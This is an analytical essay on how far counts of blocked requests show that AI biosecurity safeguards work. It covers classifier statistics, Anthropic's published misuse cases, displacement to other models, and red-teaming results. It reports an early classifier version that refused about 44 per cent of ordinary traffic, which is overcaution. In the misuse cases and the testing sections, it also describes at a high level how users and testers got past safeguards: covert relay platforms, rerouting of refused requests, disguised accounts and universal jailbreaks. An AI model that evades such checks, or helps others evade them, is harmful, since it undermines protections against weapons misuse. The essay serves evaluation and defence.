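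The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking the base rate, which is how common something is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, accounts for the base rate by calculating precision as if 8 per cent of queries were malicious. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, does the same for rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The rate in the invented example is one in a million, so a precision figure from either test would be far too optimistic there.

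The example's false-positive rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a new version of the company's classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earlier version had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on such queries. The figure of 100 dangerous conversations is an assumption, since no public figure exists.

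*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the new version, gives the same 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate on production traffic, without limiting it to harmless queries. If dangerous queries are very rare, nearly every refusal is a false alarm, so the refusal rate is nearly the same as the false-positive rate. A company can then estimate its false-positive rate fairly well by counting refusals. It can't estimate recall this way, because recall also depends on how many dangerous conversations went unflagged.

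Most of a real detector's alerts can also be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless cases, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When 2 per cent of cases were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. If 0.1 per cent of cases were attacks, 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be correct, by the paper's calculation.

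Precision also depended on the kind of harmless cases included. With attacks still at 2 per cent, it was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless cases were ordinary, and 3.9 per cent when they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. Biology has many harmless requests that resemble attacks, so the same classifier would probably have lower precision on a service popular with virologists than on one used mainly for homework.

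OpenAI has published both measures for the biology safeguards on its 2025 ChatGPT agent. The monitor that judged whether biology content was dangerous had a recall of 83.8 per cent and a precision of 64.7 per cent on a deliberately difficult test set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous exchanges. The recall figure is useful, though real attackers may behave differently from the test cases. The precision figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer.

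A classifier with low precision can still be useful. The one in the invented example flags about 50,000 of 100 million conversations, including 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. Reviewing the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, which is feasible for a large company. A count taken after this review would be much closer to the number of dangerous requests caught, so a company should state whether it counted before or after review.

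### What random checks can and cannot find

A company can measure its classifier's precision by reading the flagged conversations. To estimate recall, someone also has to look for dangerous conversations among those the classifier passed, most obviously by reading a random sample.

Reading a sample of unflagged messages works when missed cases are common. In the study of mistreated chatbots, a reviewer read 29 messages that the detector had not flagged and found 4 that it should have flagged. That is about 14 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 31 per cent, so even this small check revealed a serious weakness.

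Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations hardly works for something as rare as a weapons attempt. By the statistical rule of three, if none of *n* randomly chosen cases shows an event, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is at most 3/*n*. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no attempts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

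The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and warns them not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

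Here the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 in 100 million conversations. The reviewers' clean result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 missed cases. In the invented example the classifier missed 5, and a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of them.

Finding one missed case wouldn't narrow the estimate much either. Cook (2023), in *First time seeing a rare event*, calculates that one event in *N* cases gives an approximate 95 per cent range for the true rate of 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N*. For one missed case in 10,000, that range is equivalent to between 1,000 and 47,000 missed cases in the full 100 million.

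To be 95 per cent sure that the classifier missed fewer than 10 dangerous conversations, reviewers would have to read about 26 million conversations and find no dangerous ones. At five minutes each, this would take more than two million hours. If the classifier missed 10 and the reviewers read a fraction *f* of all conversations, the chance that they find none of the 10 is (1 − *f*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 0.26. The rule of three gives 30 million because it doesn't account for the sample being a large share of the total.

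The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one in 100,000 harmless conversations to be dangerous, they would report about 260 false cases. A company could use an AI model to read the conversations, but it would then need to know what share of dangerous conversations the model catches. An auditor can improve the odds of finding dangerous conversations by sampling more heavily from topics where they are more likely, such as virology, though this helps less with attempts that users have disguised.

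### Estimating the total from two detectors

A company could estimate how many dangerous conversations it has missed by applying a method called capture-recapture to overlapping lists of those it has found. Ecologists use the method to estimate how many animals they have not caught. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch another group and see what share of it is marked. Epidemiologists apply the same method to overlapping lists of patients. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* traces the underlying idea to at least 1787.

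Suppose a company runs two detectors over the same stored conversations. A classifier that reads the text finds 60 cases that experts confirm as dangerous. An account monitor that looks for suspicious patterns of use finds 50. Thirty cases appear on both lists, so the company knows of 80 different cases.

The classifier caught 30 of the account monitor's 50 cases, or 60 per cent. If it catches 60 per cent of all dangerous cases, its own 60 cases imply a total of 100. The usual formula gives the same answer:

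estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The company knows of 80 attempts out of an estimated 100, so neither detector caught about 20. Because these numbers are small, the total has a 95 per cent range of roughly 85 to 115 from chance alone. Even so, the company can estimate what it missed without reading millions of random conversations.

The estimate depends on conditions that *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out for its own two lists. Nobody should enter or leave the population during the study, and the researchers must be able to tell when a case is on both lists. Every case must be equally likely to appear on a given list, and being on one list must not change a case's chance of being on the other.

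AI misuse probably violates the last two. Almost any detector can catch a crude request for a recipe, but all of them may miss a well-disguised research project. Suppose the service also had 100 dangerous conversations that looked like vaccine research, and both detectors missed them all. The lists would still contain 60 and 50 cases, with 30 in common, so the formula would still give a total of 100. The true total would be 200, and the classifier's recall would be 30 per cent instead of 60.

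Epidemiologists know this problem from disease reporting. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe or chronic cases. When the same cases tend to appear on both lists, the estimated total is too low and reporting looks more complete than it is. Two classifiers that one company trained on similar examples would very likely tend to catch the same attempts, so an estimate based on them would also be too low.

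Safeguards that work one after another can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a classifier blocks a request and the user leaves, the account monitor has too little activity to detect a suspicious pattern, so the two lists overlap too little. The company can avoid this by running both detectors on the same complete set of stored conversations, though this again leaves out customers with zero data retention.

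Two lists alone can't show whether the conditions hold, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can look for dependence between them. For AI misuse, a useful third list would come from outside the company's detectors, perhaps from police investigations or another developer's records. Even with a third list, the estimate would miss any kind of case that no source can detect, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

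### How companies come to publish the cases they do

Published cases have a different weakness: they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic chose its five because they were notable and novel, and it could choose only from cases it had found, which depend on where it looks. All five users had evaded its regional controls. That may be because most worrying biology requests come from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, or because its investigators were already tracking relays and fake accounts. Such tracking wouldn't find a scientist who worked under a real name at a university in a permitted country, and the 30-day sweep would have missed that scientist too.

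Investigators are also more likely to find careless people, such as the developers of the chikungunya platform. More careful operators may exist, but nobody can tell how many from the published cases.

Readers can easily mistake the results of a narrow search for a measurement. McPhillips reported that Anthropic had identified about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", although Anthropic had described most of them as ordinary civilian science.

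Anthropic also had other reasons to publish. The cases support its call for verified access, and they remind customers that Claude is good enough at biology to be worth misusing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* compares AI companies' constant hints about how smart their products are to elevator music, though it calls Anthropic's misuse reports "quite insightful". The Associated Press story on WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report appeared two days after an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over the dangers of AI. The resignation can hardly explain a report that covers eight months of investigations, but the share sale might have given the company a reason to look responsible.

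But a share sale also gives a company a reason to keep quiet, since Claude's work on the orthopoxvirus application may worry investors. Disclosure also risks bad headlines, lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI did not announce its own cases, which became public through a newspaper. A rise in published cases may therefore reflect a change in what companies want to disclose, and a company's silence is no evidence that its service is free of misuse. These incentives do not mean that Anthropic's cases are false.

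One genuine example is enough to prove that a kind of misuse exists, even if Anthropic hand-picked it, however the company found it and whatever its motives for publishing. If Anthropic's account of the chikungunya platform is accurate, covert relays for virologists exist. That is useful for other developers to know, and they could not have learned it from a count of blocks. A single case can also disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, but it can't show that the safeguard usually works or how often people attempt misuse. Whether these five cases count as misuse depends partly on what the scientists intended.

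### What social-media platforms measure instead

Social-media companies have dealt with a similar problem for years. In 2018, YouTube began publishing the number of videos it removed. It later added an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which it announced in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. YouTube makes this estimate by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*.

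Meta does much the same for Facebook and Instagram and calls the result prevalence, which it describes as a measure of the violating views it failed to prevent. A removal count leaves out those views, just as a count of blocked attempts leaves out the attempts that got through.

The method works well for common harms. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the fall to language models that helped close gaps in its enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events. Meta reports that about 91 per cent of its enforcement on Facebook was correct, a figure comparable to precision.

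Outsiders have checked some of this work. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Barnett called YouTube's approach "thoroughly sensible" after reviewing company documents and interviewing its data scientists, though Google had hired him. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) comes with an assessment that the company's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. An AI developer could commission similar reviews.

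The same sampling would work badly for biological weapons. At Facebook's rate for nudity, a random sample of 100,000 views contains about 75 violations, enough for a decent estimate. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, a sample of the same size would usually contain none. Meta has this problem with its own rarest violations and can give only an upper limit for them, such as 0.04 per cent of views for terrorist propaganda. Under the same limit, a service with 100 million conversations could include up to 40,000 dangerous ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes Pinterest's method, which handles rare violations partly by pooling several days of data into weekly figures. Pooling helps somewhat, but measuring something as rare as one in a million would take far more data than a week of samples provides.

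Prevalence also treats every view as equally harmful. That is a reasonable simplification for a violent video, which does more damage as more people watch it. In biology, a single conversation that gets a capable person past a difficult step could matter more than thousands in which curious teenagers ask about ricin. Meta's measure also leaves out private messages. Nearly all chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can't sample them.

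### Figures that would make a count informative

A company that wanted outsiders to learn something from its number of blocks could publish these figures with it:

- the number of people or projects behind the blocks, with repeat attempts grouped together as far as possible
- the number of users and conversations that the safeguards covered, and the share of traffic that reviewers could not read because of zero data retention
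- the definition of a dangerous request, and the date of every change to the definition or the classifier
- the recall of the whole set of safeguards, measured with test requests planted in the traffic, with a margin of error
- the number of flags that reviewers examined, and how many they confirmed as dangerous
- the number of confirmed cases in which the model had already given useful help
- the number of confirmed cases that each detection method found, and how many they had in common

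Knowing the recall, the share of real attempts that are blocked, would make the biggest difference. If tests put it between 60 and 90 per cent, 90 confirmed blocks would imply between 100 and 150 attempts, of which 10 to 60 got through. That is still a wide range, but far narrower than the 10 to 8,910 that the count alone allows. This estimate would hold only if the requests planted in the tests were about as hard to catch as real ones.

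## Does a block show that harm was prevented?

Even a company that knew its recall exactly would not know how much harm its blocks prevented. A request can be dangerous in content although the person who sent it would never hurt anyone. A block prevents harm only if all of these hold:

- The user, or whoever directs the user's work, has a harmful aim.
- The model's answer would have brought them closer to it.
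- They cannot get equally good help somewhere else.

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions can reduce the total. Suppose reviewers confirm that 1,000 blocked requests had dangerous content. If 50 came from people who intended harm, the answer would have mattered to 10 of those, and 5 of the 10 had no other source of help, then the blocks set back 5 weapons projects. That would justify a great deal of filtering, but a company that knew only the number of blocked requests could not tell whether it had set back 5 projects, 500 or none.

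The conditions also conflict with each other. A scientist at a state laboratory is more likely than a curious student to be part of a weapons programme, but needs less help and has a better idea where else to look for it.

### Did the scientists have a harmful aim?

Anthropic does not know what the people in its five cases wanted. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company could not say whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work. Anthropic closed the accounts because it thought missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. That is a sensible rule under uncertainty, but it means outsiders can infer little about a user's purpose from a ban.

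Andrew Weber was much surer, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, and he read Anthropic's document before its release. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw it early and spoke of "bad actors" trying to use AI covertly.

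Weber told the newspaper that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that AI companies must therefore deny access to those countries' researchers. Anthropic does not name the countries in its cases, and a country with a weapons programme also has many biologists who do not work for it. Governments disagree about which countries have such programmes. In an essay on the reactions to Anthropic's cases, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, as saying that the US State Department accuses North Korea and Russia but only suspects Iran and China, while China and Russia accuse the United States.

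Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the cases cannot support a reading like Weber's. He told Gounder that nobody can determine from them how the research was related to a state weapons programme, if it was at all. He said that studying the pathogens is not suspicious on its own, because they are endemic in parts of the world and threaten public health now. This point fits the three virus cases better than the two on venoms and toxins. Koblentz added that a military institute does not imply an offensive programme, since the American military also sponsors research on diseases that could endanger its troops. Gounder notes that up to $2 billion could soon move from the US National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon under a new biodefence agreement, so the military might also fund more American research on infectious disease.

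Koblentz also said that before judging, he would want to see the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic knew some of this, such as the military institute in the chikungunya case and the state support for the venom research. But it withheld the names, so outsiders cannot look up what the scientists have published or who funds their laboratories. Weber and Koblentz drew very different conclusions from the same document, and readers cannot test either conclusion.

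Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, doubted that the work was alarming. He told *Science* that many of the experiments, perhaps all, were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article that draws on the *Science* story. Virologists often study what mutations already seen in nature do in a suitable virus or a stand-in for one. They can learn from this how a virus spreads or how to treat the disease.

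Andersen may well be right about most of the experiments. The chikungunya application fits his description less well, because Anthropic says it aimed to make the virus more harmful. Wain-Hobson objects that the United States bars federal money for gain-of-function research of this kind. Weapons programmes also need basic research, so describing the laboratory work that way doesn't show what somebody else intends to do with the results.

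### What does the secrecy prove?

Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, gives most weight to the users' behaviour. He writes that in all five cases they tried to hide their identity and get round the guardrails, which he considers "hardly traits of conscientious researchers". He complains that none of the experts in the press had mentioned this behaviour.

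Koblentz had in fact discussed it with Gounder. He said the evasion could reflect a wish to keep the work secret, which can indicate a weapons programme, or scientists' ordinary wish to use the most powerful tools available for their research and careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same assistance as their American and European colleagues. Wain-Hobson's best reply is that Koblentz asks for context about people who took care not to identify themselves, even though scientists establish trust partly by saying who they are.

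Both sides treat the secrecy as one piece of evidence, but its value depends on what the users were hiding. Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to disguise their location, whatever their work. Suppose that 1 in 100 biologists who use Claude from such countries works for a weapons programme. All 100 disguise their location, so an investigator who learns that one of them did so should still put the chance that this person works for a weapons programme at 1 in 100.

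Hiding the content of the work is different, because a user can reach Claude without doing that. Suppose 60 per cent of the weapons scientists keep the names of the agents vague, and only 10 per cent of the other biologists do. The chance that a user who keeps them vague works for a weapons programme is then about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate that, when weapons scientists are rare, an innocent explanation can remain much more likely even after a fairly strong warning sign.

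Only the toxin researcher's deliberately vague progress reports are clearly this more telling kind of secrecy. In the chikungunya case, the zero-retention service hid the content of requests, but the platform's operators chose that service, and their customers may not have known or cared. The bird flu researcher used a privacy-focused email provider and an automatically generated username. These hid the researcher's name as well as their location, but someone breaking the location rules would have an obvious reason to hide both.

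### When the researcher does not know

Even an honest interview with the scientists might not reveal whether their work was meant for weapons. Most researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, did not know that they were working on weapons. Anthropic recounts in a footnote that Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

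A junior Biopreparat scientist with access to Claude could have described the work sincerely and passed an identity check, but the description would still have been wrong because the harmful aim belonged to the people who ran the programme. That is a good reason for Koblentz to ask about institutions, money and the state as well as the individual. It also makes Andersen's view less reassuring, since research that a scientist sees as basic biology may have a different purpose for whoever commissioned it.

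But the example of Biopreparat can be taken too far. If innocent behaviour is compatible with a hidden programme, then no scientist in a suspect country could ever show that their work was harmless. The Soviet case is a reason to look for the evidence on Koblentz's list, but it cannot replace that evidence.

### Would the answer have helped?

Even if one of the five scientists did work for a weapons programme, a block would have held the programme back only if it needed Claude's help. According to Wain-Hobson, Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no example from Anthropic that researchers could not have achieved without AI. But Eloit added that AI puts such protocols within reach of more people, and he considers the risk that somebody discovers entirely new ways to increase virulence "very real". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised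 Anthropic but took no part in the September document, warned that people may be overestimating how much current models can help with malicious biology, according to Dnews.

AI may help trained scientists mainly by saving them time. A laboratory with high-containment facilities could presumably have written its own orthopoxvirus application without Opus 5, but not in an hour. Saving a few weeks might matter a lot if it happens at every stage of a long project, but very little if the team then waits a year for funding. Anthropic says tests showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

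Beginners are easier to study, because researchers can measure whether they complete a task at all. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes, chance could easily produce a gap like this or hide a real one. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to less than a quarter of what it would be otherwise, or nearly tripling it.

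Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks and estimated that a novice with AI was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate counts for less than the main result because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and because the researchers had not planned the analysis before the trial.

A small gain on each task could still produce a large gain across a whole project. If a project required success at three tasks in a row, and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7 times. If the true multiplier were at the bottom of the interval, that chance would fall by more than half. At the top, it would rise 18-fold, although the completion figures make such a large rise very unlikely. The trial shows that mid-2025 models could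 not reliably enable beginners to finish the work, since about 95 per cent of the group with AI did not.

Hong and colleagues' result doesn't establish what a block prevents in late 2026, because the models have improved and no similar laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The result is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who rarely fail at the steps that stop beginners. A trial meant to measure what a block prevents should use a model with its safeguards removed, as Anthropic did in its own trials of weapons planning. A block withholds whatever the model would otherwise have said, so a trial in which the model refuses some questions will understate that help.

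### The argument over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots can help a beginner make a weapon often point to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they examine past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these examples, they identify what a person needs for such a technical project and argue that a language model can express those things in words.

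Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their test case was producing one live virus, and they report that the models guided them through it accurately. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Their test shows that the text was accurate, but not that a beginner could act on it. Hong and colleagues watched beginners do lab work with newer models, and very few succeeded. The bomb-maker's case is also hard to use as evidence of what a block achieves. It suggests that a determined person can overcome a lack of training, but he did so years before such chatbots existed, so a safety classifier would not have stopped him.

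The trial may underestimate a real attacker's chances. Before Hong and colleagues published it, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, warned that laboratory studies of this kind may run for much less time than a real attempt would take, and that participants may lack a real attacker's motivation and grit. A study can also exaggerate the danger if its tasks are too simple, or if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would first have to find.

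Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, focused mainly on the tests that developers run themselves. They reviewed eight companies and found that automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public question sets. One of the hardest sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Models had beaten the experts, which Ho and Berg considered significant.

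A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model poses little danger, but a high score is much harder to interpret, because answering questions about laboratory work doesn't require the manual skill, equipment and materials that the work itself does. The companies gave too little detail about many of their other tests for outsiders to interpret the results. For example, in one planning trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the threshold would seem to be 125 per cent, and Anthropic did not explain whether a score could exceed 100 per cent.

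Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They thought Anthropic had been largely justified in adding protection to Opus 4 as a precaution. Brent and McKelvey sound much more alarmed, yet they also consider the usual tests inadequate and fear that these create a false sense of security. They disagree with Ho and Berg mostly about what to assume while good evidence is missing.

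Some researchers try to fill the gap with judgement. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a simple model that uses historical cases, expert opinion and forecasts from comparable events to convert a test result into an estimate of risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology questioned over 100 national security specialists, and 70 per cent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Such opinions are useful for planning, but the experts have the same thin laboratory evidence as everyone else.

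The companies have argued that a dangerous-looking answer may give little real help. In the spring of 2026, the Stanford biosecurity expert David Relman said a chatbot he was testing for an unnamed company had explained how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. Alex Sanderford, who leads Anthropic's safety enforcement, replied that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that such expert testing does not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

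Sanderford's distinction is sound, but it applies equally to the answers that a classifier stops. If a company plays down a chatbot's instructions as only plausible-sounding text when they reach a user, it cannot fairly count an attack as prevented when a filter catches the same instructions.

### Could they get the help elsewhere?

A blocked user can turn to another source, which is called displacement. The effect of the block is then the difference between the help the two sources give. If Claude would have saved a team ten weeks and a competitor's model saves it nine, blocking Claude delays the team by one week. The chikungunya platform's automatic rerouting is the clearest known attempt at displacement in biology, though no outsider has shown how good the substitute's answers were.

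Other large companies' models are the easiest alternative. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports, based on biosecurity experts' accounts, that several widely available chatbots gave them detailed information on turning pathogens into potential weapons. The experts were hired to test the products and may be better than most people at getting answers. Still, a user blocked by one company has reason to try another.

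Outsiders cannot work out how much a block by Anthropic or OpenAI achieves unless they know how other companies' models respond to the same request. Public information about those models' safeguards is uneven. When Ho and Berg reviewed it in June 2025, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about whether they tested their models for biological risk. That was over a year ago, and a company may have safeguards without writing about them. Ho and Berg found that comparisons were rare even for the models' abilities, because companies seldom run each other's tests. Their example was OpenAI's o4-mini, which was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4 but had no published result on Anthropic's planning trial.

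A user can also move to an older or weaker model from the same company, and Anthropic's fallback does this automatically. Anthropic's earlier models have lighter safeguards, so a scientist with an unusual research question would meet fewer obstacles, as the bird flu researcher apparently did. The substitute can be much less capable, but the models a company regards as safe to fall back on also improve over time. Opus 5, the current fallback for biology, is much more capable than the models the bird flu researcher used.

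Freely downloadable models are the hardest alternative to control. The developer can train such a model to refuse, but users who run it on their own computers can retrain it to answer. The developer cannot read their requests, put a classifier in front of the model or close an account. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three models that Brent and McKelvey found to give accurate guidance, can be downloaded, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough hardware can keep using it. Their finding is therefore evidence that a model's answers can help an attacker, but it also suggests that blocking such answers today may not deny the attacker much. A block on a newer model prevents little if a downloadable model from 2024 already handles the task well, so blocks matter most for tasks that only the newest restricted models can do.

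How long that lead lasts is disputed. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that, because of Chinese models, Anthropic's restrictions delay access by less than a year. The biologist opposes the restrictions, and the estimate assumes that Chinese models are as close behind in dangerous biology as they are in general abilities. If the estimate is roughly right, a company would have to say that its blocks postpone access to help, and by how much.

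AI systems other than general chatbots also matter here. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus, which they describe as the first organism not seen in nature to be created with generative AI. They also cite a warning by researchers at several universities that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. These models take more expertise to use than a chatbot, so a trained scientist whom Claude turns away might be able to use one, but a beginner probably could not.

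### When a block helps anyway

A block can still do some good when the user has alternatives, because switching takes time and effort. The developers of the chikungunya platform had to write and test software to get around Claude's refusals. That work was manageable for a business that could spread it over dozens of customers, but it would be a bigger burden for a person working alone. If the substitute makes mistakes, beginners are also set back more than experts, because they are less able to notice a wrong answer.

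Delaying a weapons project is useful if somebody uses the extra time, for example to find the project. Suppose the authorities have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering it. A block that adds six months to the project gives them about a 26 per cent chance of discovering it during that extra time. They gain much less if the people behind the project spend those months waiting for a better model, because they buy no equipment and recruit no helpers while they wait, which leaves the authorities less to discover.

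The extra time also helps other kinds of protection. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that outlines nine strategies aimed at a range of actors who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. A block on a chatbot is one layer in such a scheme, and it can help even if it only makes an attacker more likely to fail at a later step, such as obtaining materials.

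In the chikungunya case, detection may have been the most valuable result of the block. The scientists could take their question elsewhere, but the blocked request led Anthropic to a covert platform, and Anthropic warned governments and other AI companies. The warning gave them useful information even if the application was harmless and another model wrote it.

Blocking can also make detection harder. While users believe that Claude will help them, they leave a record that investigators can follow, at least where the company retains data. If a block leads them to switch to a model on their own computer, that record ends. A company that wants to prevent harm therefore has to weigh the benefit of withholding help against the chance to learn more about the user. Outsiders cannot tell how it made that choice from the number of blocks it publishes.

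## What can outside testing show about the safeguards?

Testers who play the attacker know how many requests they sent and which ones a safeguard should have stopped, so they can calculate the share of those that got an answer. A company that counts its blocks does not know how many dangerous requests it missed, and it often cannot tell what the people whose requests it blocked wanted.

Developers call outside testing "red-teaming" when the testers have permission. The testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer questions it should refuse. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly all questions of a forbidden kind, because someone who has one can keep asking such questions and getting answers.

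### How much each kind of tester can see

| Tester | What they can observe | What they usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Whether the product on sale answers, with all its safeguards on | Which safeguard stopped a request, whether anyone flagged the account, and how the model would have answered without safeguards |
| Bug-bounty hunter, whom the company pays for weaknesses | Whether a jailbreak works on questions that the company chose, over many permitted attempts | Whether the same attempts would have got an ordinary user banned |
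| Contracted expert | Whether an answer is scientifically sound, sometimes on an unreleased model or one with its filters off | Whether the company fixed the problem properly afterwards |
| Government institute with special access | How different companies' safeguards compare, and how close a jailbroken answer comes to that of an unprotected model | What real users ask, unless the company shares its records |

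Account bans are hard for outsiders to test, because reviewers might close an account only weeks into a project. A member of the public can find out only by continuing until they are banned. Testers with permission presumably wouldn't be banned, because the company invited them to attack it.

A proper test of account bans would need the company's help. Its reviewers would have to handle test accounts without knowing which accounts were tests, and the company would record when they closed each one and what the tester had learned by then. The published results described here cover only the models' answers.

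### The UK AI Security Institute's results

Britain's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced models since the government set it up in 2023. Its staff pose as attackers, with the cooperation of the leading companies. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

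The effort needed to break the safeguards has increased a lot, though. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

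Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, similarly reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The extra layers of safeguards that companies have built around biology evidently make jailbreaking slower.

The institute found almost no correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes strong safeguards mainly to the developer's work on them. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and even weaker evidence about a competitor's model.

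The 7-hour figure comes from one attack on one unnamed model from 2024 or 2025, and another expert might have needed an hour or a week. The institute also warns that getting an answer from a model may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

### Anthropic's bug bounties

Anthropic has published more about tests of its classifiers than most developers have about theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper it published in January 2025, describes a trial in which it invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers defended well against universal jailbreaks, and the trial showed that strong protection was possible.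 But that version also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which hardly any customer would have accepted.

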